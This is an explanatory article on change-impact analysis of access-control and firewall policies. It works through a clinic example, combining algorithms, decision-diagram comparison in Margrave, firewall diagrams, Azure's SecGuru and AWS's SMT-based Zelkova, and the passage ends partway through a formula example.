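# Change-impact analysis of access-control policies: computing which decisions an edit alters

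## What a policy edit changes and why the text does not show it

An access-control policy is a set of rules that determines which requests a computer system permits. For example, a hospital might use one for patient records, and a company might use one for files it stores in the cloud. Because rules overlap, an administrator who edits one rule can alter decisions they did not consider. Change-impact analysis compares the old and new versions of a policy to compute which requests now get a different decision.

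*A Rigorous Framework for Specification, Analysis and Enforcement of Access Control Policies* (2016) describes the aim of change-impact analysis as finding the unintended consequences of a modification. Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues presented an early tool for this, Margrave, in *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (2005). Amazon Web Services (AWS) now offers similar policy comparisons using SMT solvers, programs that find values satisfying a logical formula or prove that none exist. The same question arises outside security when someone amends an AI system's standing instructions and wants to know what the system will now do differently. Access-control policies are an easier place to start because their rules have exact meanings.

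### Requests, rules and defaults

A request is one attempt to do something. A certain requester asks to perform a certain action on a certain resource, under conditions such as the time of day. (Policy languages often call the requester the "principal", a word that in writing about AI means someone else: the person or organisation whose instructions a system should follow.)

A rule joins a condition to an effect, which is either permit or deny. A policy is a collection of rules plus a combining algorithm, the procedure that settles the decision when several rules match. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft from the standards body behind the older policy language XACML, defines several such algorithms and lets users add their own. Margrave supports three:

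- Under deny-overrides, one matching deny rule makes the decision deny, whatever the other rules yield.
- Under permit-overrides, one matching permit rule makes it permit.
- Under first-applicable, the first matching rule in the list decides.

If no rule matches, the decision is "not applicable". XACML also has a fourth value, "indeterminate", for when evaluation fails, for example because of a network error. Fisler and colleagues leave this value out of their model.

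Whether a "not applicable" decision lets the requester in depends on the enforcement point, the component that guards the resource. In XACML 3.0 (OASIS 2013), a deny-biased enforcement point grants access only on a permit, while a permit-biased one refuses access only on a deny. The standard does not define how a plain "base" enforcement point responds to "not applicable". The 2026 draft strongly advises against treating "not applicable" as permission wherever applications can phrase a request in any legal syntax. For example, the same location can be written as several different web addresses, and one that the deny rule fails to match would get through.

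### One added rule, eight requests

Take a clinic with two roles (nurse and contractor), two actions (read and write) and two types of record (open and sealed). That makes eight possible requests, provided that every requester has exactly one role. The proviso is an environment constraint, meaning an assumption about which requests can occur. Without it, a nurse who also works as a contractor would add further cases. The clinic's enforcement point is deny-biased, and its old policy has three rules:

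1. Permit nurses to read all records.
2. Permit nurses to write open records.
3. Permit contractors to read open records.

Someone now adds a fourth rule: deny everyone everything on sealed records.

| Request | Old decision | New decision, deny-overrides | New decision, permit-overrides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nurse reads open | permit | permit | permit |
| Nurse reads sealed | permit | **deny** | permit |
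| Nurse writes open | permit | permit | permit |
| Nurse writes sealed | not applicable | **deny** | **deny** |
| Contractor reads open | permit | permit | permit |
| Contractor reads sealed | not applicable | **deny** | **deny** |
| Contractor writes open | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable |
| Contractor writes sealed | not applicable | **deny** | **deny** |

The old policy has no deny rule, so its rules never conflict and it gives the same eight decisions under all three algorithms. The new policy's decisions depend on the algorithm. Under deny-overrides, four decisions change. Only one of these removes access, by stopping nurses from reading sealed records. The other three go from "not applicable" to "deny", but the enforcement point was already refusing those requests, so users notice no change.

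Under permit-overrides, no one loses access. The old permission for nurses to read all records overrides the new prohibition, so nurses can still read sealed records. If the edit was meant to lock those records, it failed, and its wording does not show this.

Under first-applicable, the outcome depends on where the new rule goes. If it goes above rule 1, the policy makes the same decisions as under deny-overrides. If it goes below rule 1, the policy makes the same decisions as under permit-overrides, because a nurse's request to read a sealed record has already matched rule 1. The new rule's position relative to rules 2 and 3 makes no difference, since those cover only open records.

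It would be a mistake to dismiss the three changes from "not applicable" to "deny" as bookkeeping. With a permit-biased enforcement point, the old policy would have let contractors read and write sealed records, and under deny-overrides the edit would take access away from all four requests in the change. Even with a deny-biased one, the difference can surface later. Suppose the clinic next year adds a rule that permits contractors to read sealed records for an audit. Added to the old policy, this rule works. Added to the new policy under deny-overrides, it does nothing, because the explicit deny still wins. AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* gives a live version of the trap: a statement denying access to account reports goes on blocking them after someone adds another policy that grants them. (Under permit-overrides the audit rule would win, so there the three changes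 have no such after-effect.)

### The change set and the comparison verdicts

Write $P(r)$ for the decision that policy $P$ gives on request $r$. The change set is the set of all requests on which the two versions disagree:

$$\{\, r : P_{old}(r) \neq P_{new}(r) \,\}$$

For the clinic under deny-overrides it has four members, and under permit-overrides three.

A reviewer wants to know which requests changed and how the decision on each one changed. An ordered pair of decisions records the change, such as permit to deny or not applicable to permit. Three possible decisions give nine ordered pairs, of which three mean no change, leaving six kinds of change. Margrave works with sixteen pairs because Fisler and colleagues add a fourth result for requests that an environment constraint has ruled out. They decline to rank the kinds of change by danger. Which change is worrying depends on the purpose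 of the edit. A change from deny to permit may leak data, but if the edit is meant to publish something, the worrying change is one that removes access.

A coarser comparison is often enough, one that checks only whether each version permits any request that the other does not. The two yes/no answers combine into four possible results, which Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025) set out in *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*. The names used for them below come from AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*.

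| Access lost? | Access gained? | Verdict on the new version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| no | no | equivalent |
| no | yes | more permissive |
| yes | no | less permissive |
| yes | yes | incomparable |

Under deny-overrides, the clinic's new policy is less permissive than the old one. Under permit-overrides, the verdict is "equivalent", although the change set still has three members. Both results are correct because the verdict compares who is granted access, while the change set compares decisions. Two versions with an "equivalent" verdict may therefore still behave differently after the next edit or behind a different enforcement point.

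"Incomparable" is the verdict most likely to surprise a policy author. If the clinic's edit also permits contractors to write open records, then under deny-overrides one request loses access and another gains it. Both the old and new policies permit four requests, so comparing the totals would not reveal the change.

The reliability of such results depends on whether the analysis is sound and complete. A sound analysis never reports "no change" when there is one, and a complete analysis reports only real changes. AWS describes the same two guarantees for its own comparison tool: a property the tool confirms holds in every possible scenario, and a violation it reports corresponds to at least one scenario that really occurs under the policy.

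The clinic shows how each can fail. A reviewer who tries out the four requests on open records finds no difference and concludes that the edit changed nothing, which is unsound. A crude tool that reports a change for every request matching the new rule would be sound here, but not complete: under permit-overrides it would list the nurse reading a sealed record, whose decision stayed the same. Both properties also hold only relative to the environment constraints. If some nurse does work as a contractor, an analysis that ruled this out has not examined that person's requests. (The word "complete" has a second use in this field. In *A Rigorous Framework* a complete policy is one that applies to every request, and the clinic's old policy is not complete in that sense.)

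### Comparing the text and comparing the meaning

Reviewers usually check an edit with a line-by-line text comparison, which marks added and deleted lines. For the clinic, it shows one added line that denies everyone all access to sealed records. Nurses lose access to those records under deny-overrides but keep it under permit-overrides. The comparison looks the same in both cases because the combining algorithm is set in a part of the file the edit did not touch. The comparison also does not show that, before the edit, the policy did not cover three of the four requests the new line denies.

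Standard good practice can go wrong in the same way. OASIS recommends a deny policy as a backstop, so that "not applicable" never reaches the enforcement point. If the clinic appends "deny everyone everything" as the last rule under first-applicable, the four uncovered requests become denials and everyone keeps their existing access. Under deny-overrides, the same rule locks out the entire staff.

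An edit's wording can even suggest the opposite of its effect. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) describe a musician who wants to publish some songs and lyrics from cloud storage. One statement in the policy allows everyone to fetch everything and another denies everyone everything, so the policy permits nothing. The musician edits only the deny statement, to exempt two groups of files. A text comparison shows two file paths added to the deny statement, but the edit opens those files to the public.

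An edit can also change much of a policy's text without changing any decision. For example, splitting rule 1 of the clinic's policy into "permit nurses to read open records" and "permit nurses to read sealed records" alters no decision. In a user study by the same three researchers, 41 people reviewed an edit that likewise left the permitted requests unchanged. When asked which file paths the edit had removed, 39.0% answered correctly using the raw policy files, and 92.7% did using a summary of the policies' meaning. The task measures how readily people see a change that is not there, but not how often they miss a real one.

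A text comparison is a sound but incomplete test of whether two policies make the same decisions. Identical files, including the combining algorithm, give identical decisions, but different files may do so too. The comparison also doesn't show which requests get a different decision after an edit.

The meanings of computer programs are hard to compare in general. Fisler and colleagues point out that comparing policies avoids much of this difficulty because policy languages are so restricted, which allows a tool to compute richer differences between policies than between ordinary programs.

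### When nobody has written down what must stay true

An older way to check a policy by its meaning is to state a property, such as "Nurses can read every record", and test whether the policy satisfies it. The clinic's old policy satisfies this property, but the new one under deny-overrides does not. A checking tool would prove this with a counterexample, a concrete request for which the property fails. In this case, a nurse asks to read a sealed record and the decision is deny.

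This works only if someone thought to state that property. Suppose the clinic's only written requirement were that no contractor can read a sealed record. The old version passes because no rule permits it, and the new version passes under any of the three algorithms. The check therefore misses the fact that the nurses have lost their access.

Fisler and colleagues use this gap to argue for comparing policy versions. In their example, a company finds sensitive information on a public web page, an administrator hastily changes the policy, and the information disappears. They then ask, "how do you know what else changed"? The company has no formal requirements to test against, but a comparison needs only the old and new policies. For the clinic, the comparison shows that the nurse lost access, even if nobody thought to check nurses' access.

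Change-impact analysis cannot determine whether the loss was intended, so whoever reads the output has to judge that. Fisler and colleagues tried this on a university grading policy whose errors they had already found by testing properties. They report that they found most of those errors again by closely reading the comparison output alone. The result is encouraging, but the policy was small and they knew what was wrong with it, so it doesn't show how well an administrator would do with an unfamiliar policy.

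A reviewer can also combine the two methods by stating a property of the edit itself, such as "no decision about open records changes", which the clinic's new rule satisfies under every algorithm. Such a requirement only makes sense for a pair of versions. It is often easier to write than a requirement on the whole policy, because people tend to know what an edit should leave unchanged. *The impact of adding TAs*, a Margrave tutorial from Brown University, states such a requirement for the grading policy. Giving teaching assistants some new rights should change no decision about final grades, and Margrave can test this.

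The clinic's eight requests fit in a table that anyone can check by eye. Fisler and colleagues analysed a working conference-management system whose policy has 50 yes/no variables, which allow up to $2^{50}$ combinations, or about a million billion. No one can compare two versions of that policy by listing the requests and deciding each one under both versions.

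## Comparing two policies with decision diagrams

Handling requests in groups avoids having to list them individually. A decision diagram is a graph that tests one yes/no variable at each node and ends in a decision, so a single path can represent millions of requests. Margrave turns each version of a policy into a diagram, then merges the two into a third, whose end points show how each group's decision changed.

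### Program differencing and refinement

Fisler and colleagues treat a policy as a small program and change-impact analysis as a case of program differencing, the older problem of finding how two versions of a program differ. They cite a 1990 paper by Horwitz on distinguishing semantic from textual differences between versions.

In 2004, Backes, Karjoth, Bagga and Schunter published a closer predecessor, a way to compare company privacy policies written in EPAL, an IBM language much like XACML. These policies can attach obligations to a decision, such as a duty to log the access. Policy A refines policy B if, on every request, A gives the same decision as B and imposes at least the obligations that B imposes. If the clinic began to log every read and changed nothing else, its new policy would refine the old one, but if nurses also lost access to sealed records, it would not, because some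 decisions would change.

Refinement is a useful test when an edit should leave every decision alone. But administrators often edit a policy precisely to change some decisions, and then the test fails whether or not the edit also did something unintended. Fisler and colleagues make this objection, and their tool lists the differences instead. (Margrave cannot test refinement at all, because it does not track obligations.)

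### Turning a policy into a diagram

Margrave creates one yes/no variable for each attribute-value pair that a policy mentions. An attribute is a named feature of a request, such as the requester's role, and a pair such as "role = nurse" is either present in a request or absent from it. The clinic's policy would get six variables, for two roles, two actions and two types of record. Since the clinic assumes that each request has exactly one of each, we can represent the same information with three variables, which keeps the example smaller. They record whether the requester is a nurse (if not, a contractor), whether the action is a read (if not, a write) and whether the record is sealed (if not, open).

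Here are the diagrams for the clinic's old policy (nodes A1 to A4) and its new policy under deny-overrides (B1 to B4).

| Node | Test | If yes | If no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | nurse? | A2 | A3 |
| A2 | read? | permit | A4 |
| A3 | read? | A4 | not applicable |
| A4 | sealed? | not applicable | permit |
| B1 | nurse? | B3 | B2 |
| B2 | read? | B3 | B4 |
| B3 | sealed? | deny | permit |
| B4 | sealed? | deny | not applicable |

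A reader looks up a decision by starting at the first node and following the answers. Under the old policy, a contractor's request to read an open record goes from A1 to A3 to A4 and ends at permit.

Every path tests the variables in the same order, though it may skip some. Identical parts appear only once, which is why A2 and A3 both lead to A4. The diagram omits a test if both answers lead to the same place. The new policy denies everyone access to sealed records and lets nurses do anything with open ones. The decision on a nurse's request therefore no longer depends on whether the action is a read, so B1 leads straight to B3 for nurses.

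Under these conventions, two policies that make the same decisions have the same diagram, as long as both use the same variable order. Splitting the clinic's first rule in two, as in the previous section, produces the same four nodes, so a tool can immediately detect that no decision has changed.

Fisler and colleagues tried other representations first. They wrote policies as logical formulas in disjunctive normal form (a list of alternatives, each a list of conditions), but the formulas grew too large to be practical. They also encoded policies for Alloy, a general-purpose tool that searches for examples satisfying a logical specification. With the most natural encoding, Alloy ran out of memory on less than a third of the conference-management policy.

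### How Apply merges two diagrams

Margrave builds a small diagram for each rule and merges these into a diagram for the whole policy. The merging procedure, Apply, walks through two diagrams at the same time. Write $\langle a, F_0, F_1\rangle$ for a node that tests variable $a$ and leads to $F_0$ on "no" and $F_1$ on "yes". If both diagrams start with the same variable, then

$$\mathrm{Apply}(\langle a,F_0,F_1\rangle,\langle a,G_0,G_1\rangle)=\langle a,\ \mathrm{Apply}(F_0,G_0),\ \mathrm{Apply}(F_1,G_1)\rangle$$

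In words, Apply keeps the test, merges the two "no" branches and merges the two "yes" branches. If the second diagram, $G$, starts with a variable that comes later in the order, then

$$\mathrm{Apply}(\langle a,F_0,F_1\rangle,G)=\langle a,\ \mathrm{Apply}(F_0,G),\ \mathrm{Apply}(F_1,G)\rangle$$

Here $G$ does not depend on $a$, so Apply carries the whole of $G$ into both branches.

Apply uses the combining algorithm at the diagrams' terminal nodes. Under permit-overrides, it can stop as soon as either diagram reaches permit. Under first-applicable, it can stop as soon as the first diagram reaches permit or deny.

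Environment constraints go through the same procedure. A constraint is a diagram with two end points, true and false. Apply keeps the policy's decision where the constraint is true and replaces it with a fourth end point, "excluded by constraint", where the constraint is false. The clinic's policy has 64 combinations of answers across all six of its variables, and the assumption that each request has one role, one action and one record type excludes 56 of them.

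Leaving such constraints out can produce strange counterexamples. XACML allows one request to carry several values for the same attribute. When Fisler and colleagues first checked their university grading policy, Margrave found a request in which a student asked both to receive a grade and to assign one. The policy permitted receiving grades and had no rule about students assigning them, so it permitted the whole request, including the forbidden action. The researchers could have tightened the policy, but they chose to assume that such requests never occur. That assumption is safe only if the software that assembles requests never combines two actions. Similarly, the organisation's managers decide whether one person may hold two roles, and no analysis of the policy can confirm whether they allow it.

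### The comparison diagram

To compare two versions of a policy, Margrave runs Apply again with a different rule for end points. Apply now continues until it reaches the end of both diagrams, then records the pair of results. For the clinic, the resulting diagram has six nodes.

| Node | Made from | Test | If yes | If no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C1 | A1 and B1 | nurse? | C2 | C3 |
| C2 | A2 and B3 | read? | C4 | C5 |
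| C3 | A3 and B2 | read? | C5 | C6 |
| C4 | permit and B3 | sealed? | **permit to deny** | permit to permit |
| C5 | A4 and B3 | sealed? | **not applicable to deny** | permit to permit |
| C6 | not applicable and B4 | sealed? | **not applicable to deny** | not applicable to not applicable |

One request reaches "permit to deny" and three reach "not applicable to deny". These are the same four changes as in the table of eight requests, but Apply found them without going through the requests one by one. At C5, it handled nurses who write and contractors who read as a single case, because both versions treat the two groups alike from that point on.

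Of the sixteen possible end points, four mean no change and six are the changes between decisions described in the previous section. The other six are changes to or from "excluded by constraint" and appear only when the two versions have different constraints. For example, if the clinic stops assuming that no nurse works as a contractor, some requests go from "excluded by constraint" to permit.

A user can also ask about one type of change at a time. Margrave replaces the end point for that change with "true" and all the others with "false", which leaves a diagram of exactly the requests whose decisions changed in that way. The user can then ask which roles occur in it, or check whether it contains any request about a certain resource. Martin and Xie (2007), in *Automated Test Generation for Access Control Policies via Change-Impact Analysis*, use such comparisons to generate requests for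 testing a policy.

### How large the diagrams get

Each node in a merged diagram comes from a pair of nodes, one from each input, so the merged diagram has at most as many nodes as the product of the two inputs' node counts. Counting end points, the clinic's old diagram has 6 nodes and its new one has 7, so the limit is 42, and the comparison diagram has 10. Having sixteen end points instead of four can leave fewer identical parts to share, but it does not raise the limit.

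This limit is useful only if the input diagrams are small, and in the worst case a policy's diagram grows exponentially with the number of variables. Its size depends heavily on the order in which it tests them. Suppose a hospital has $k$ wards and permits a request if, for at least one ward, the requester works there and the request concerns that ward's records. People may work on several wards, and one request may concern several wards' records. Each ward has two variables, one for staff and one for records.

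If the diagram tests the variables ward by ward, it needs $2k$ tests, because after each ward it only has to record that no match has turned up yet. If it tests all the staff variables before any of the record variables, it needs $2^{k+1}-2$ tests, because it needs a separate branch for every combination of wards on which someone might work. For the same policy with 20 wards, the first order takes 40 tests and the second takes 2,097,150.

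A tool can fail on a policy that would have been easy with another variable order. Fisler and colleagues were optimistic because engineers who verify hardware regularly use decision diagrams with hundreds of variables. A security specialist at a major American financial institution told them that its typical policies had 5 to 20 attribute-value pairs, and put the upper limit at about 100. The policies of a European bank described in a published case study appeared to need at least 432, which is still within the range they cite from hardware but far more than they tested Margrave on.

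### Teaching assistants and final grades

In the starting version of the grading policy, faculty can assign and view both internal and external grades, and students can receive external grades. External grades are the final grades, and faculty must take responsibility for them. Someone then adds teaching assistants to the policy and carelessly gives them the same rights as faculty.

Margrave's comparison lists eight changes, all from "not applicable" to permit. Each appears as a row of ones and zeros with one column per variable. For instance, the row 00101001 has ones in the columns for external grades, assigning and teaching assistant, so it stands for a teaching assistant who assigns a final grade. The eight rows cover assigning and viewing both kinds of grades, by teaching assistants who are also students and by those who are not. Four of the rows concern external grades, and Fisler and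 colleagues argue that a vigilant user would see at once that something was wrong. No row covers a faculty member who is also a teaching assistant, because that person could already do all of this.

After the authors corrected the policy, the comparison showed changes only for teaching assistants and internal grades. Their next edit lets relatives of faculty members take courses and receive external grades. All the resulting changes concern receiving grades, as they should, but some involve people who are themselves faculty. Two professors married to each other could each assign and receive final grades, because each is both faculty and faculty family. This mistake is harder to find. The authors write only that the output would "hopefully" lead a maintainer to think of this case. The rows don't mark it as a problem, and a reader who did not know the rule against holding both powers might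 well miss it.

The number of rows is also a poor measure of how much has changed. A later version of the example, a tutorial from Brown University, gives each attribute an extra variable for values that the policy does not name, such as some other role. The output again has eight rows, but every row now has a dash in the column for other roles. The dash means that the decision is the same whether or not the requester has such a role, so each row covers two combinations, and a row with ten dashes would cover 1,024.

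### A policy from working software

The grading policy was small enough to check by hand. For a more realistic test, Fisler and colleagues chose Continue, the conference-management system with 50 variables, which several academic conferences had already used. Krishnamurthi wrote the first version. After testing revealed errors involving people with conflicting roles, Continue's developers adopted an explicit access policy, which the researchers translated into XACML.

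The policy's diagram has 1,268 nodes, or 817 after the environment constraints are applied. Reading the policy and building the diagram took about two seconds on a 1.5 GHz computer, and applying the constraints took another 20 milliseconds. Comparing two versions then took 2 milliseconds and produced a diagram of 1,133 nodes. If the other version was about as large, the theoretical maximum was about 670,000 nodes, hundreds of times more than the actual result. One would hope for such a small result when two versions share most of their structure.

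The test is good evidence of Margrave's speed, because nobody had designed the policy to suit the tool. It is weaker evidence of usefulness, because the paper reports the size of the comparison but does not describe any unintended change that it revealed in Continue. The paper also acknowledges that Margrave's raw output is not ready for end users, and suggests removing redundant rows, grouping results by attribute and tracing each change back to the policy file.

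### What Margrave leaves out

Margrave covers only part of XACML. It leaves out the "indeterminate" result, obligations, the different data types for attribute values, complex conditions, requests made on behalf of several subjects, and hierarchical resources. Fisler and colleagues thought that simulation and testing would probably suit some of the complex conditions better.

The missing data types matter most for comparing versions. Margrave treats an attribute-value pair as a label. Suppose the clinic permits contractors to read records before 18:00, and an edit moves the limit to 17:00. Margrave could represent "before 18:00" and "before 17:00" as two variables, but it cannot infer that the second implies the first. It would correctly find that requests between 17:00 and 18:00 lose access. It would also find that requests made before 17:00 but not before 18:00 gain access, although such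 requests cannot exist. It would therefore report the two policies as "incomparable" when the new one is less permissive, so the analysis would be sound but not complete.

The user can fix this case by adding an environment constraint that anything before 17:00 is also before 18:00. A policy with hundreds of numerical limits would need a great many such constraints. The authors expected that representing the numbers inside the diagram would make it grow enormously.

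### Firewalls, where conditions are ranges of numbers

Firewall rules consist almost entirely of numerical limits. A firewall permits or denies packets, the small units in which data crosses a network, so each packet is a request. A rule typically specifies ranges for the sender's address, the receiver's address, a port number at each end and the protocol. The addresses have 32 bits each and the ports 16 each, so there are $2^{96}$ possible combinations even before counting the protocol. Many firewalls use first-applicable and deny any packet that no rule matches.

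Firewall decision diagrams, which Gouda and Liu developed, suit this setting better than yes/no variables do. Each node tests a whole field, such as the sender's address, and each arrow out of it carries a range of values. Take a toy firewall with sender addresses from 0 to 255 and three rules:

1. Deny everything from senders 50 to 59.
2. Permit anything to port 80.
3. Deny everything.

The policy's diagram first tests the sender. Senders 50 to 59 lead to deny, and all others lead to a test of the port, where port 80 leads to permit and every other port leads to deny.

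Now an administrator narrows the first rule to senders 50 to 54. Comparing the versions involves cutting the sender's range wherever either diagram has a boundary, which gives four pieces (0 to 49, 50 to 54, 55 to 59 and 60 to 255). The versions differ only on 55 to 59. For those five senders, the old version denied every packet, while the new one tests the port and accepts only port 80, so the change set consists of their packets to port 80. The first rule had covered every port for these senders, but narrowing it opened only port 80 because later rules still deny the rest.

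First-applicable also limits what each type of edit can do, since a rule never decides packets that a rule above it matches.

- Inserting a rule can change only the packets that it now decides, and among those only the ones that the rules below would have decided differently.
- Deleting a rule hands the packets it used to decide to the rules below, and a decision changes only where they disagree with it.
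- Modifying a rule has the same effect as deleting it and inserting the modified version in the same place.
- Swapping two neighbouring rules matters only for packets that match both, and only if one rule permits and the other denies. If there are other rules in between, these can also start or stop deciding packets.

Liu's *Change-Impact Analysis of Firewall Policies* (2007) and the longer *Firewall policy change-impact analysis* (2012) present algorithms that take a firewall policy and a proposed change and compute the change's exact impact, so that an administrator can check an edit before committing it. Liu tested the algorithms on real and synthetic policies, found them efficient enough for practical use, and notes that they also work for other rule lists, such as those in routers. The same comparison can be used when neither policy is an earlier version of the other. The University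 of Texas System's patent application *System and method of resolving discrepancies between diverse firewall designs*, which goes back to a June 2005 filing, uses decision diagrams to find where two or more firewall designs differ.

The project described in *firewall decision trees* (2021) built a comparison tool for large company networks. It first tried to work out which packets each rule decides by subtracting the rules above it, one after another. But policies usually end with a rule that drops everything still undecided. That last rule overlaps with every other rule, so the program had to subtract all of them from it, and this single step took too long to be practical. The project then switched to the diagrams of Liu and Gouda.

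### SecGuru and the filters of a cloud provider

When *Model Checking Firewall Policy Configurations* (2009) surveyed methods for analysing firewalls, most relied on decision diagrams. The alternative was to write the policies as logical formulas and use a solver to search for a packet that the policies treat differently. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, used this approach in SecGuru, a tool that Jayaraman, Bjørner and colleagues (2016) describe in *Automated Analysis and Debugging of Network Connectivity Policies*.

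One of their examples shows why people should not work out such differences by hand. A router at the edge of a datacenter blocks packets that arrive from outside with the datacenter's own addresses as their source. An edit narrows one of these rules from 171.64.0.0/15 to 171.64.0.0/18. The number after the slash is how many leading bits of the address are fixed, so the rule shrinks from 131,072 addresses to 16,384 and releases 114,688. The accompanying explanation names two released blocks, which together hold only 49,152 addresses, and omits every address that begins with 171.65. The "/15" is probably a misprint for "/16", which would make the totals agree. But the same one-digit error in a live router would be just as easy to overlook, and it would affect 65,536 addresses.

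SecGuru translates a list of rules into a formula that is true of exactly the packets that the policy permits. Write $r_i(x)$ for "packet $x$ matches rule $i$" and $P_i(x)$ for "the rules from number $i$ onwards permit $x$". Under first-applicable,

$$P_i(x) = \begin{cases} r_i(x) \lor P_{i+1}(x) & \text{if rule } i \text{ permits} \\ \lnot r_i(x) \land P_{i+1}(x) & \text{if rule } i \text{ denies} \end{cases}$$

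After the last rule, the formula is false, because the device denies any packet that no rule has matched. Azure's other packet filters use deny-overrides, so their formula requires that some permit rule matches and no deny rule does. In both cases the formula is only about as long as the policy. It represents addresses and ports as binary numbers, which the solver, Z3, can compare directly, so it doesn't need to state separately that one range lies inside another.

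If policy $Q$ replaces policy $P$, the packets that satisfy $P \land \lnot Q$ lose access and those that satisfy $\lnot P \land Q$ gain it. If the solver proves that neither formula has a solution, the policies are equivalent.

If there is a solution, the solver returns a single packet. An administrator needs to know about all of them, and asking for one packet after another could go on for billions of rounds. SecGuru expands each packet into a box, meaning one range for each field:

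1. Find one packet on which the two policies differ.
2. Lower and raise the limits on its first field as far as possible. At each attempt, ask the solver whether the larger range would take in a packet that is not part of the difference.
3. Do the same for each of the other fields, keeping the ranges already found.
4. Record the box, exclude it from the search and start again, until no differing packets remain.

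A box has the same form as a firewall rule, which makes the output easy for administrators to read. But some differences need many boxes. If the difference consists of the values 0 to 3 and 6 to 7 in each of four independent fields, it takes 16 boxes, and every further such field doubles the number. SecGuru can therefore put several ranges into one field of a box, so that a single entry can describe the whole difference. Jayaraman and colleagues note that their method does not always find the shortest description. They also write that firewall decision diagrams can list simple boxes compactly, but not boxes with several ranges in a field.

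In one comparison, the new version of a router's policy adds one line that permits any packet marked as belonging to an "established" connection. SecGuru's report has six rows, one for each combination of TCP control flags that the line lets through. (TCP is the protocol behind most internet connections.) Together, the rows show the edit's effect much more clearly than the word "established" does. The router now accepts every valid TCP packet from anyone, except those that open a new connection.

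Listing the differences took an average of 1.5 seconds with simple boxes and 3 seconds with combined ones on Azure's real policies, which had 200 to 1,000 rules. Comparing pairs of artificial policies that had nothing in common took 78 to 100 seconds with 1,000 rules each, and 28 to 59 minutes with 15,000. Such pairs are the worst case because the tool has to describe everything in both policies, whereas an ordinary edit leaves most of a policy unchanged.

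Jayaraman and colleagues also tried a later version of Margrave, redesigned around first-order logic. Its developers, in *Margrave Query Based Policy Analysis*, put expressiveness ahead of speed. This version did not scale to some of Azure's large router policies and did not list the complete differences in compact form. These results are not evidence against the 2005 tool, which worked with diagrams, and SecGuru's speed does not show that solvers are better than diagrams in general. Jayaraman and colleagues accept that a solver may, in the worst case, be much slower than an algorithm made for firewalls. For them, the main advantage was that one tool could handle all of Azure's devices, whichever combining algorithm each one used.

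Azure's hardest case was an old filter at the edge of its network that had grown to more than 3,000 rules over several years of ad hoc edits. Updates to it often cut off connections by mistake. The engineers reduced it to fewer than 1,000 rules without a major outage, relying mainly on SecGuru's other function, which checks a policy against stated properties. They listed the connections they understood, tested every proposed edit against that list, and added to the list after each edit. They put connections that nobody understood into a group called "don't cares", which they were free to change.

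## Comparing cloud policies with SMT solvers

The packets that SecGuru analyses have a fixed number of fields, each with a fixed number of bits, but requests to a cloud provider consist largely of names, which can be almost any length. A single statement in an AWS policy can cover every file whose name begins with "cs240/", including files that don't exist yet. AWS uses a tool called Zelkova to compare such policies. Zelkova turns them into formulas about text and passes the formulas to SMT solvers.

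### Why one variable per value breaks down

Margrave gives each attribute-value pair its own variable, which works for a clinic because it has only a few roles. AWS policies, however, contain many patterns, in which an asterisk matches any number of characters and a question mark matches exactly one.

A tool could give each pattern a true-or-false variable, but it would also need constraints describing how the patterns relate. For example, the patterns "cs240/\*", "cs240/Exam\*" and "\*.pdf" give eight combinations of values, two of which are impossible because any name that matches the second pattern also matches the first. A diagram without this constraint would report impossible changes, as Margrave does with time limits. A person could supply the constraint here, but with dozens of patterns, working out which combinations can occur is itself a hard problem.

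The vocabulary also keeps growing. Customers name their own resources, and each AWS service publishes its own list of actions. Nick Jones, who presented a policy analysis tool at the cloud-security conference fwd:cloudsec in 2022, counted more than 13,000 permissions and at least seven ways to approve or deny an action.

### A bounded search

*Automated Verification of Access Control Policies Using a SAT Solver* (Hughes and Bultan, 2008) handles more of XACML than Margrave did. Its tool reduces each policy to three sets of requests: those the policy permits, those it denies and those on which evaluation fails. The tool then checks whether a set from one policy lies inside the corresponding set from another. It does this with a SAT solver, which looks for true/false values that satisfy a formula. If the first set isn't inside the second, the solver's solution is a counterexample.

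One of their examples is a voting policy that denies votes from anyone who is under 18 or has already voted. Someone combines it, under permit-overrides, with a second policy that lets people look up the results. The tool finds that a 17-year-old who has already voted can send a single request with two actions, "vote" and "getresult". The second policy permits the request, so this person can vote as often as they like.

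To express all this with yes/no variables, the tool has to limit how many values each attribute can take. Hughes and Bultan point out that if the limit allows only strings of fewer than six characters, the tool can represent "vote" but not "getresult", so it misses the flaw. Their analysis is sound when the attributes have a limited number of values and the user sets the limit high enough. For names of any length, finding no counterexample proves only that there is none within the limit.

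Like Margrave, the tool can report false problems because it treats "under 18" and "under 21" as unrelated, though this did not happen in the experiments. On the Continue policy, each question took roughly one to three seconds, and the SAT solver took at most 15 milliseconds of that. Margrave needed 1.1 seconds to convert the policy once and then answered every question almost instantly, but it could not process the voting policy or the medical policy.

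### The formula for an AWS policy

An AWS policy is a list of statements, each of which allows or denies certain requests. A statement lists requesters, actions and resources, and may add conditions. AWS combines the statements using deny-overrides and refuses any request that no statement allows, so the order of the statements doesn't matter.

In 2018, Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, described how Zelkova translates such a policy. Write $[\![S]\!]$ for "the request matches statement $S$". The policy permits exactly the requests that satisfy

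$$\Big(\bigvee_{S \in \text{Allow}} [\![S]\!]\Big) \land \lnot \Big(\bigvee_{S \in \text{Deny}} [\![S]\!]\Big)$$

A policy allows a request if at least one allow statement matches it and no deny statement does. A statement matches a request if the requester, action and resource each match one of the values the statement lists, and all the statement's conditions hold.

The formula is either true or false, so it does not distinguish requests that a deny statement refuses from requests that no statement covers. Zelkova can therefore return "equivalent" even though some decisions have changed, as with the clinic's edit under permit-overrides.

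The paper's own example concerns a university course, cs240, that keeps its exam and the answers in cloud storage. Policy X lets students fetch the exam and lets teaching assistants fetch both files. Policy Y lets everyone fetch everything in the course folder, except that students cannot fetch the answers. All the statements concern the same action, fetching a file, so we can leave it out:

$$X = (\text{who}=\text{students} \land \text{file}=\text{Exam}) \lor (\text{who}=\text{tas} \land (\text{file}=\text{Exam} \lor \text{file}=\text{Answer}))$$

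$$Y = (\text{file is in cs240/}) \land \lnot(\text{who}=\text{students} \land \text{file}=\text{Answer})$$

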